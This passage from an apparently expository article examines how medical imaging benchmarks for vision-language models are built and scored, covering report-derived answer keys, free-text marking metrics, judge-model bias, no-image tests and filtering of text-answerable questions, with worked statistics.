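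Adding the option "cannot be determined" deals with a different problem, questions that have no answer in the image. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes something similar for MedCalc, a text-only test of medical calculations. An AI auditor flagged 26.6% of MedCalc's 1,047 test answers as probably wrong, and physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven of their reviews. Some questions were unanswerable, and the paper suggests changing their key to "N/A" instead of deleting the questions.

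A "cannot be determined" option would reward a model that recognizes the limits of a single X-ray. But if it were the correct answer whenever a question mentioned a previous scan, a model could choose it from the wording alone. To prevent this, a test maker could ask some of the same questions with the previous scan attached, so that the correct answer depends on which images the model has. The option doesn't help with omissions, because when a report leaves out the heart, the test maker can't tell from the report whether the heart is visible and normal.

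A test can also use reports to choose the questions but not the answers. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) analyzed 3,215 heart MRI reports to find what cardiologists and radiologists regularly record, then took the answers from measurements of other patients' images, such as the volume of the left ventricle. This keeps the reports' omissions and hedging out of the key, but it works only for features that someone has measured or outlined.

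*MedBenchAgent* (2026) describes an automated system that builds questions from existing image annotations. In an audit of 1,000 questions, six failed, none because of an answer unsupported by the annotations. Four of them asked for a breast cancer risk category but listed types of finding as the options. The audit compared the answers with the annotations, so it would not have caught a mistake in the annotations.

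A hospital that has only reports could train an image model and ask a radiologist to check the scans where the model's answer differs from the report. In the knee data, the labels from the reports had an AUC of 0.892 against the experts, and an image model trained on those labels had 0.896. The two tended to be wrong on different findings, and their average reached 0.927. Test makers should not let such a model set the answer keys, since it may share weaknesses with the models they want to test.

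## How free-text answers are marked

Free-text questions, such as item E, have no answer options, so a model can't gain points by guessing among them. Butsanets and colleagues asked about pathology on the same CT and MRI images in both formats, and GPT-5 answered 41.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 15.8% of the free-text ones. Guessing could explain most of the gap. A model that knows 15.8% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options would score 15.8 + 84.2/4, or about 37%.

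MedGemma-4B scored 30.6% on free text, from which the same calculation predicts about 48% with options, but it scored only 36.8%. The options may have made the questions harder for it, or its free-text answers may have been marked too generously. Asking for free-text answers does not fix a stem that gives the answer away, as in item A.

### Marking two answers to item E

The reference answer to item E is "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, likely pneumonia". Suppose one model rewords this as "Airspace opacity at the right base, most likely infection", which a radiologist would probably accept. Another names the wrong side, answering "Consolidation in the left lower lobe, likely pneumonia". The table shows roughly how common methods would mark the two answers.

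| Method | Reworded answer (right) | Wrong-side answer (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| BLEU-4 (runs of words) | 0 | 0.50 |
| CheXbert (labels) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph (medical terms) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Judge model | Probably right | Wrong, if the judge notices the side |

All but BLEU-4 and the judge model use the F1 score, calculated here as:

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the answer + items in the reference)

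The wrong-side answer shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so its F1 for words is 2 × 7 / (8 + 8), or 0.88. The reworded answer shares only "the", "right" and "likely". BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation, finds the fraction of the answer's runs of one, two, three and four words that also appear in the reference, then multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. The wrong-side answer scores the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5, or 0.5. The reworded answer scores 0 because no run of three words matches.

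Some measures, such as BERTScore, compare embeddings instead of words, which helps with synonyms. But according to *RadSEM* (2026), both kinds of measure may reward text for naming the same body parts and diseases as the reference, even when the text contradicts it.

CheXbert is a program that sorts the statements in a chest X-ray report into 14 fixed labels, such as "consolidation" and "pneumonia". None of the labels records the side of the body, so the wrong-side answer gets full marks. The reworded answer gets half marks if CheXbert labels "airspace opacity" as "lung opacity" and "infection" as "pneumonia". *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) counted uncertain labels as not positive. Under that rule, the reworded answer would score 0 if CheXbert labelled "likely pneumonia" as uncertain.

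RadGraph extracts medical terms and the relations between them, for example that a consolidation is located in a lobe. It records the side, but only as one term among several. It also misses synonyms. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ClinFusion*, their paper on a medical vision-language model from Alibaba: "the liver appears enlarged" gets no credit when compared with "hepatomegaly is present", although the two mean the same.

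Long answers can raise a RadGraph score too, because they are more likely to contain a matching term. When Yuan and colleagues scored a longer but worse version of the output, RadGraph F1 on one chest X-ray set rose from 16.3% to 33.0%, while the score from a judge model fell from 36.7% to 33.6%.

A judge model can recognize synonyms and should detect when an answer names the wrong side of the body. Butsanets and colleagues gave Mistral Large the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, with instructions to accept any answer of similar meaning. These instructions leave some cases unclear, such as whether "infection" is close enough to "pneumonia".

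Two reviewers also marked 380 of the answers without knowing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with each reviewer on about 94% of answers about body parts, but on only 81% and 77% of those about pathology. The sample was balanced between answers the judge had accepted and rejected, so the rates for the whole test may differ. Even so, marking errors could easily change the order of GPT-5, Lingshu-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, which scored within 0.3 points of one another on free-text pathology questions.

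### True findings that count as errors

Most research on free-text marking concerns whole reports, in which a model has to describe everything important on a scan. Yuan and colleagues mark these by having GPT-4.1 compare the model's report with the radiologist's and sort the abnormalities into matched, missed and hallucinated. An abnormality counts as hallucinated if the radiologist's report rules it out or doesn't mention it. The score is again an F1, calculated over abnormalities.

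Suppose the X-ray behind item E also shows an enlarged heart, which the report omits. A model that describes the consolidation, the effusion and the enlarged heart gets two matches and one "hallucination". Its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 80%, while a model that describes only the consolidation and the effusion scores 100%. Correct findings could often be penalized this way, since the reports that Kobayashi and colleagues checked left out nearly half of the enlarged hearts.

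Yuan and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the tested model the reason for the scan and the body areas to cover, both of which GPT-4.1 extracts from the radiologist's report. Scores rose with this information, and ClinFusion-8B clearly outscored another medical model, Lingshu-7B, though the two had scored nearly the same without it.

Supplying the reason for the scan is realistic, but supplying the list of areas is more questionable. The list comes from the answer, so telling a model to cover the liver on a chest CT reveals that the radiologist wrote about the liver. GPT-4.1 was told not to reveal any findings, but the choice of areas can still hint at them. And if the radiologist omitted a finding in a listed area, a model that reports it still loses points.

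### Credit for a normal report

Radiologists describe normal X-rays in stock phrases. In MIMIC-CXR, 1,136 of 62,101 normal training reports have identical findings sections, according to *RadMatch* (2026). That paper introduces a metric that counts errors and uses it to score one fixed normal report submitted for every patient, which is the free-text equivalent of always answering "no".

On MIMIC-CXR, three models beat the fixed report, but by only 0.25 to 0.46 errors per report. The fixed report does well mainly because it never claims disease, so it never does so falsely. Its statements that findings are normal hardly affect its score. On two sets of CT reports, it scored the same as an empty page, and on another it made only 0.06 fewer errors per report.

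Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring What VLMs Don’t Say* that models can get high word-overlap scores with repetitive, generic text that leaves out clinical terms.

The choice of measure can also decide which model ranks first. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their system with others on the IU X-ray set. It had the highest BLEU-4 score, but its CheXbert F1 of 0.202 was below the 0.211 and 0.273 of two competitors. Testers can give readers something like a chance level for free text by reporting the score of a fixed normal report beside the models' scores.

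### Judges that favor familiar text

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether judge models favor their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The bias for each answer is:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

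If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model does not get a bias score merely for writing good answers.

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged 0.91 places on radiology questions, though the differences between specialties could be due to chance. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when Ansari and colleagues revealed them.

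Longer answers also ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling of length. Some may have deserved the higher rank. The physicians' own review of the answers could help settle this, but it was still incomplete.

These questions were text-only, and the judges had no reference answer. Marking item E against a reference answer leaves less room for a judge's style preferences, so the bias there is probably smaller.

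A judge may also favor models that learned from its own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 general prompts. They trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies in pairs. Their score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own "student", a copy trained on its answers, exceeds the average of the win rates that two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it.

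The score averaged 16% to 28% for the pairs that included Gemini, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. These models are all old, and Li and colleagues found the effect mainly on subjective questions. The same conditions could still arise if a test maker used one language model both to write free-text questions from reports and to mark the answers. A vision-language model trained on similar questions from that language model might then gain points for its style.

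Using several judges from different companies, as Ansari and colleagues suggest, should help. Checking the judge's marks by hand for each tested model separately should also help, because a good overall agreement rate can hide leniency toward one model.

### How well the marks agree with radiologists

Yuan and colleagues compared eleven metrics with six radiologists' rankings of four anonymous reports for each of 300 X-ray and CT cases. Their own judge-based metric did best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.511 with the experts' consensus. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so if there were no ties, the metric ordered about 76% of pairs as the experts did. It picked the experts' top report in 55.5% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice.

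The radiologists didn't fully agree with each other either, with an overall Kendall's W of 0.665 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all six ranked every case, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of about 0.60 between pairs of radiologists. The metric's Spearman correlation with their consensus was 0.572. A single radiologist would probably agree more with the consensus than with another radiologist, since a consensus evens out individual differences. The metric therefore falls short of a radiologist, but by less than the gap between 0.511 and 1 suggests. Two of the four ranked systems were versions of ClinFusion, so the metric still needs testing on a wider range of systems.

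Pooling reports on different patients can inflate the correlation between an automatic score and radiologists' judgments. *RadRef* (2026) analyzed ReXVal, a set of 200 reports on 50 chest X-rays in which radiologists had counted the errors. Across all the reports, the number of errors had a Kendall correlation of 0.546 with report length, so a program that only counted words would seem to agree with radiologists quite well. *RadRef* therefore compares only reports on the same X-ray, as Yuan and colleagues did.

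Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested ten language models as judges on 444 reports covering many kinds of scan. They prompted each judge to count errors and give an overall accuracy score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Kendall correlation with experts' scores, at 0.463. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 mini, a much older and smaller model, both reached 0.447. These correlations pool reports from different patients, so differences in the reports' length and difficulty may account for part of them.

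More reasoning didn't reliably help. With GREEN, an existing metric in which a language model looks for errors in a report, Claude Opus scored 0.449 at low reasoning effort and 0.200 at high effort. Developers have since released newer models, but these results give little reason to assume that they are better judges. Training a judge on experts' scores worked well only for reports similar to those in the training set. A Qwen3 model trained this way scored 0.578 on the set it was trained for and 0.185 on another.

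Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 introduce one to three errors into correct reports. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when more than one finding was missing. Such a judge would score short reports too high, especially the fixed normal report.

Some teams report closer agreement. For *RadJEPA* (2026), people and a panel of language models scored 500 generated reports from 0 to 5 against the originals. The panel's combined score was within one point of the human score 94.2% of the time. But a report needed at least 4 points to count as acceptable, so a one-point difference could decide whether it passed. The five raters' pass/fail decisions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

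Results in the wider medical literature are just as mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, marking instructions and models. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. Test makers therefore have to check a judge on chest X-ray diagnoses before using it to mark them.

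### Hiding part of the X-ray

Even a perfect judge only compares one text with another, so its marks can't show whether the answer came from the image. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, test this by hiding parts of chest X-rays. They add disease labels to the boxes that mark the location of findings in two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR. They then compare a model's report on the original X-ray with its reports on versions that have some of the boxed areas covered.

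The comparison can reveal two kinds of shortcut:

- In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the testers cover it. For the X-ray behind item E, it would report the consolidation with the right lower lobe hidden.
- In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a visible finding when the testers cover a different one. It might report the consolidation only while the effusion on the other side is visible.

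Ruffini and colleagues tested eight vision-language models and found that shortcut behavior varied substantially between models and between the two datasets. The models whose reports scored best on the original X-rays did not always depend most on the relevant part of the image, so ordinary report scores are a poor guide to whether a model uses the evidence for each finding.

Neither pattern is always a fault. A box may not contain all the signs of a disease, so a model could still detect it from what remains visible. Radiologists also use one finding to interpret another, as when fluid around the lungs makes heart failure more likely. Covering a patch may also disrupt a model's answer just because such images would have been rare in its training data.

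Control patches can help with the last of these. For their yes/no questions, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn on each of 452 chest X-rays. They also made versions with a black rectangle of nearly the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position across the chest. If both patches change the answers equally often, the cause is probably the patch itself rather than the loss of the finding.

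A model writing a whole report can also manage without the image by continuing from what it has already written. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and Subramanian, who gave models the beginning of a report along with either the real image or a blank one. The more text they supplied, the less difference the real image made. A one-sentence answer, like the one to item E, gives the model less text to build on, though the question can still provide clues.

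*CheXthought* (2026) used 300 chest X-rays to test models with regions of the image hidden and with no image at all. Without the image, every model reported signs of disease every time.

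## Removing the image to see what the score depends on

In a no-image test, testers give a model the same questions with and without the images and compare its accuracy. This test works with any question set because it removes the whole image. To hide only one finding on an X-ray, testers would need someone to mark where it is.

### Two measures of what the image adds

The image effect, written Δ (delta), is the difference between the two accuracies. Asadi and colleagues use a ratio instead, which they call the mirage score:

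Δ = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with it × 100%

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions under both conditions, with these results:

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong with the image | 5 | 35 |

The model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them. Δ is therefore 15 percentage points, and the mirage score is 45/60, or 75%.

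Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score. On four-option questions, a flawless reader who found no clues in the text would score 100% with the images and 25% by guessing without them, for a mirage score of 25%. On yes/no questions, the same reader's mirage score would be 50%. Interpreting either measure requires knowing the chance level.

Δ measures how much the image helps, not how often the model uses it, because gains and losses cancel out. In the example, the image turned 20 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones. If it had changed 20 answers in each direction, Δ would be zero even though 40 answers had changed.

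Testers can learn more by comparing individual answers. Miah and colleagues give an example from InternVL3-38B, an open model. Asked which structure a large dark mass on a scan came from, the model answered "the pituitary gland" both for an unrelated picture and for a blank one, so that answer clearly came from the text. It is harder to tell where an answer came from when the model has the right image, because nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model relied on the picture, as Ben-Levi and colleagues note.

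Accuracy is more practical to measure than the mirage rate because testers can calculate it from the answer key. Ahmed and colleagues used two judge models to measure the mirage rate, and both overestimated it compared with human reviewers.

### How much accuracy models keep

Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. All four models now have successors. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). None of the six consists of questions written from hospital reports.

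On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top. VQA-RAD ranks high partly because the version that Asadi and colleagues used has 430 yes/no questions, on which a mirage score below 50% is hard to achieve.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, on every benchmark, every model scored more points without images than it gained from seeing them, but some of their own figures are inconsistent with this. In a later experiment, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%. Its accuracy with images was 68.8%, so the images added 36.7 points, and its mirage score would be 47%. The same calculation gives a mirage score of 49% for MedXpertQA-MM. The figures may come from separate runs with different prompts, in which case a no-image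 score depends on how the test is run.

The result also depends heavily on the question set. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions in two medical journals' quiz series.

| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
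| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 13 points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions but by less than 4 on the *JAMA* ones. It scored higher on *JAMA* with the images, more likely because many of those questions can be answered from the written case than because it was better at reading the *JAMA* images. Readers could not distinguish these explanations from the scores with images alone.

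These figures come from the September 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026 that tested a different group of models. The audit by Wang and colleagues, which includes questions from both series, is a partial update. GPT-5.4 lost about 12 points without images across the audit's six sets. Newer models have since come out.

### Questions that clinicians thought needed the image

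A model may do well without images because some questions in the set can be answered from the text alone. To exclude those, Gu and colleagues selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. A typical question is just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options, so guessing would score 20%.

Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 both scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. With 175 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so all four were clearly above chance. The clinicians had looked for text that would help a physician, but a model can also use patterns a physician wouldn't notice, or recall questions from its training data.

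Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with options from unrelated questions, leaving the correct answer in place. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly chance. Its accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out from the image.

The fall in GPT-5's score without the image shows that the model was using the whole group of options. It might have recognized which diagnosis best fitted with the others, or remembered the published question from its options. Many questions share the wording "What is the diagnosis?", so the options may be all that identifies a particular question. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. A simple preference for common diagnoses is less likely to explain the fall, because a common diagnosis would often still stand out among unrelated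 options.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

The wording of the prompt also affects a no-image score. In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues left the prompt unchanged, so it still referred to an image that wasn't there. They then reran GPT-5.1 with an added instruction that included the words "the image has been removed for this question. Take your best guess".

Accuracy fell with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks tested, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the unchanged prompt in 23 subject categories, higher with the guessing prompt in 5, and tied in 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two prompts were equally good.

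Asadi and colleagues propose that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the text, but when it is left to assume that there is an image, it also draws on patterns that it wouldn't use deliberately. Test makers commonly ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. If Asadi and colleagues are right, this method will miss some of those questions.

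The drop in accuracy is good evidence for the practical warning but weaker evidence that the model works in two different ways. Asadi and colleagues compared the prompts only on GPT-5.1, and the added instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, so more than one thing changed. Trying both prompts and using the higher score is the sensible way for a test maker to find out how much a model can get from the text.

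Some models decline to answer when the image is missing. On the 175 questions, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused. Gu and colleagues rightly suggest that refusing may be better than guessing. But counting each refusal as a wrong answer makes Δ very large, even if the model reads images badly.

At UCSF, Liu and colleagues instead excluded responses without a valid answer and calculated Δ only on questions the model answered both times. This avoids rewarding refusals, but if a model declines the questions with the fewest clues, the remaining questions will make it look less dependent on the image. Publishing the number of refusals separately would let readers see how much either choice matters.

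Adding an "Unknown" option may not stop a model from guessing. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 5 points. Guessing among four options instead of five also raises expected accuracy by 5 points, from 20% to 25%, so GPT-5 may have ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the rest.

### The UCSF cancer questions without the scans

The September 2026 version of the UCSF benchmark has the most direct evidence on report-derived questions. Liu and colleagues replaced the scans with a blank input for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and MedGemma-27B. Newer versions of all three model families, or rivals to them, now exist. The table gives each model's accuracy on the report-derived questions without the scan, with Δ in parentheses.

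| Scans | Chance level | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 31.6% | 60.9% (+0.7) | 39.2% (+4.9) | 35.5% (+29.1) |
| Liver MRI | 31.9% | 59.7% (−0.7) | 26.3% (+12.3) | 34.7% (0.0) |
| Lung CT | 31.2% | 68.0% (+1.6) | 66.6% (−3.1) | 43.2% (+4.1) |
| Brain MRI | 29.7% | 81.1% (−0.7) | 74.3% (+0.3) | 47.4% (−0.8) |

With the scans, Claude Opus 4.6 and MedGemma-27B had similar scores on liver CT, 61.7% and 64.5%. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6 kept almost all of its accuracy, while MedGemma-27B fell nearly to chance. Models with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how much their accuracy depends on the scans, and this difference is visible only when they are also tested without them.

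Claude Opus 4.6 scored about twice the chance level on liver questions without any scan. Liu and colleagues kept the reports private, so the model can't have memorized these questions. The remaining explanations are clues in the wording and answer options, knowledge of how cancer patients' scans usually look, and patterns in how the language model wrote the questions. The no-image test can't show how much each contributed.

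GPT-5.2's Δ of 12.3 points on liver MRI may overstate how well it reads the images, because its score without the scan was 5.6 points below chance. With the scan, its accuracy was only about 7 points above chance. A model can score below chance by consistently preferring a kind of answer that is usually wrong in that question set.

Claude Opus 4.6 did better without the scan on some schema-driven questions. Removing the scan raised its accuracy on the lung questions from 56.3% to 72.6%, a Δ of −16.3 points. Its Δ was also negative on the liver CT questions (−6.5) and on those about a separate group of private brain scans (−13.3). Liu and colleagues say at one point that the model's Δ stayed within 5 points of zero for every group of patients, but their results support this only for report-derived questions.

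To lose 16 points when shown the picture, the model must have changed at least 16% of its answers, so a negative Δ of this size doesn't mean that it ignored the picture. One possible explanation is that without a scan it chose answers by how common they usually are, which works well on a skewed set, but when given a scan it tried to interpret a picture too coarse for the task.

### Why the testers resampled patients

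Any Δ is uncertain, because a different set of patients would have given a somewhat different result. The liver CT set has 8,040 report-derived questions from only 998 cases, so about eight questions share each scan and report. A model that mistakes the main tumor for something else may get several of those eight wrong, so the set provides less information than 8,040 questions about different patients would.

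Liu and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. They draw 998 cases at random from the 998, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. They take all the questions that belong to the drawn cases.
3. They calculate Δ on those questions, using the same cases for the scores with and without the scan.
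4. They repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling by case modestly widened the margin of error in this benchmark. If MedGemma-27B's answers to all 8,040 questions were independent, its accuracy of 64.5% would have a margin of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 points when resampling by case.

Correlation between a model's results on questions about the same patient could matter far more for ReportQA, which has nearly 100 questions per report. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per patient and ρ is this correlation. With a correlation of only 0.1, ReportQA's 660,000 questions would be equivalent to about 60,000 independent ones.

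Resampling by case estimates how the result would vary with new patients from the same source, but not with a different hospital or question generator.

### Showing that the image makes no difference

Two scores can truly differ even when a test finds no statistically significant difference, though testers often conclude that they don't. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the image corrects 15 and makes another 15 wrong. Δ is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +11 points, so the image could still be adding 10 points.

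An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the tester to show that Δ is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be negligible, and then tests whether Δ lies within it. Liu and colleagues set theirs in advance at 5 points either way. They ran two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that Δ is −5 or lower and one against the possibility that it is +5 or higher. Passing both means that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −5 and +5.

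A question set needs about 860 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing at this margin if the true Δ is zero and the image changes whether the answer is right in a quarter of questions.

Liu and colleagues made 30 comparisons in all, including those on the private brain scans. With so many tests, one or two differences would be expected to look significant by luck alone. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies:

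p-value at rank r ≤ (r / 30) × 0.05

That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. GPT-5.2's Δ of +2.0 points on report-derived questions about the private brain scans has a p-value of 0.046, which would be significant if it were the only test but isn't after the correction.

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Δ differs from zero and isn't shown to be within 5 points of it | 14 |
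| Δ differs from zero but lies within 5 points of it | 3 |
| Δ lies within 5 points of zero and isn't shown to differ from it | 13 |
| Undecided | 0 |

All five of Claude Opus 4.6's report-derived comparisons fall in the third group. Based on the upper ends of the 95% intervals, the scans could have added at most about 4 points to its accuracy in any of these comparisons. This is strong evidence that the scans hardly helped, much stronger than just failing to find a difference.

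The 5-point margin is a matter of judgment, and it is less strict when a model scores close to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 51 points above chance on the report-derived brain questions, so 5 points is about a tenth of its apparent skill. GPT-5.2 scored less than 6 points above chance on the schema-driven lung questions, so an effect of 5 points would be nearly all of its apparent skill, but the test would still class it as too small to matter.

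### When a small image effect is misleading

The models received the UCSF scans as pictures of 144 small tiled slices. If those pictures didn't show the evidence needed to answer a question, the image couldn't have helped. The models may therefore be able to read scans that are presented differently.

Liu and colleagues offer three replies. MedGemma-27B scored 29 points higher on liver CT when given the same kind of picture, so the pictures contain usable information. The models did worst on measurement and grading, as one would expect from a loss of detail, but much better on recognizing findings. The pictures also sometimes lowered accuracy, so they did affect the answers.

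The first reply is convincing for liver CT but hardly applies to the other scans. On the report-derived questions, MedGemma-27B gained nothing for liver MRI, and none of the three models gained more than half a point for the main set of brain scans.

The second reply doesn't rule out that models do well on recognition questions because the text makes them easy. Liu and colleagues found that the five models together scored 51.5 points above chance on questions about swelling in the brain, but only 19.0 points above chance on grading how far a tumor pushes the surrounding tissue aside and 9.3 points above chance on lesion size in liver CT. To tell whether the text explains the difference, we would need the no-image scores for each kind of question.

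A Δ near zero on the brain questions has at least three possible explanations. The picture may be too coarse, the model may be unable to read it, or the text may already supply the answer. Having a radiologist answer from the same tiled picture would test whether it is too coarse.

A small Δ doesn't prove that a model can't interpret images, even when the image is perfect. A model that scores 81% without the scan can gain at most 19 points from it. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect reader would score about 90%, leaving 9 points to gain. When the text and the image point to the same answer, accuracy can't show which one the model used.

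Testers can get around this by using an image that conflicts with the text. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a distractor, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

The same numbers also show that GPT-5 used the images. It originally answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, so if it had ignored the new images and repeated its answers, at most the other 16.7% could have matched the new correct option. It scored 51.7%, so at least a third of its answers changed to match the new image, apart from random variation between runs. The sample is small, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Still, a model can get a good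 deal from the text and also read images.

A no-image score can also understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone. The text-only model trained on ReXVQA showed how much training on similar questions can raise that score. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on question text and options in the same way. Without images, it correctly answered 87.8% of the test questions from the AMBOSS question bank, where guessing would score about 17%, but only 34.4% of those from MedXpertQA-MM, where guessing would score 20%.

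### Removing the questions that models can answer without the image

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean. They run each model they want to compare on all the questions without the images, and remove every question that at least one model gets right. They then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images. A tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and use it to find more to remove.

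They applied the basic method to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Share removed | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
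| Gemini-3-Pro, before and after | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet these three models each answered 45% to 50% of its questions correctly without images. A filter based on one generation of models may be much less effective against the next.

The share of questions that B-Clean removes overstates how many can be answered from the text alone, because models sometimes guess correctly. A model that picks at random among five options is right a fifth of the time. The chance that three independent guessers all get a question wrong is (4/5)³, or 51.2%, so B-Clean would remove the other 48.8% of questions even if the text contained no clues. With ten guessers, it would remove 89%. The three real models' guesses are probably correlated, which would lower the 48.8%, but not below the 20% that a single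 guesser would remove.

Luck can't explain most of the pattern, though. If it did, models given the images would do about as well on the removed questions as on the remaining ones. Based on the table's figures, GPT-5.1 with the images correctly answered about 75% of the removed MicroVQA questions, compared with 15% of the remaining ones.

A tester could lose fewer good questions by running each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, and removing only the questions a model gets right every time. Random guessing would get less than 1% of five-option questions right three times in a row. However, some weak clues would remain.

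Asadi and colleagues point out that the model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Second and third place swapped on both. The two models were only 2.0 points apart on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM and 1.1 on MMMU-Pro, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

They also warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of a model that wasn't used in the filtering. The filter removes every question that the filtering models answered correctly without the images, but it leaves questions that another model could guess correctly. A new model that ignored the images could still score around 20% on five-option questions, whereas a filtering model would score zero if it ignored them and repeated its earlier answers.

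### Does filtering concentrate wrong answer keys?

After filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA with the images, less than the 20% expected from guessing. Many of the remaining questions may have wrong answer keys. A model given only the text is unlikely to match a wrong key, so the filter tends to keep those questions.

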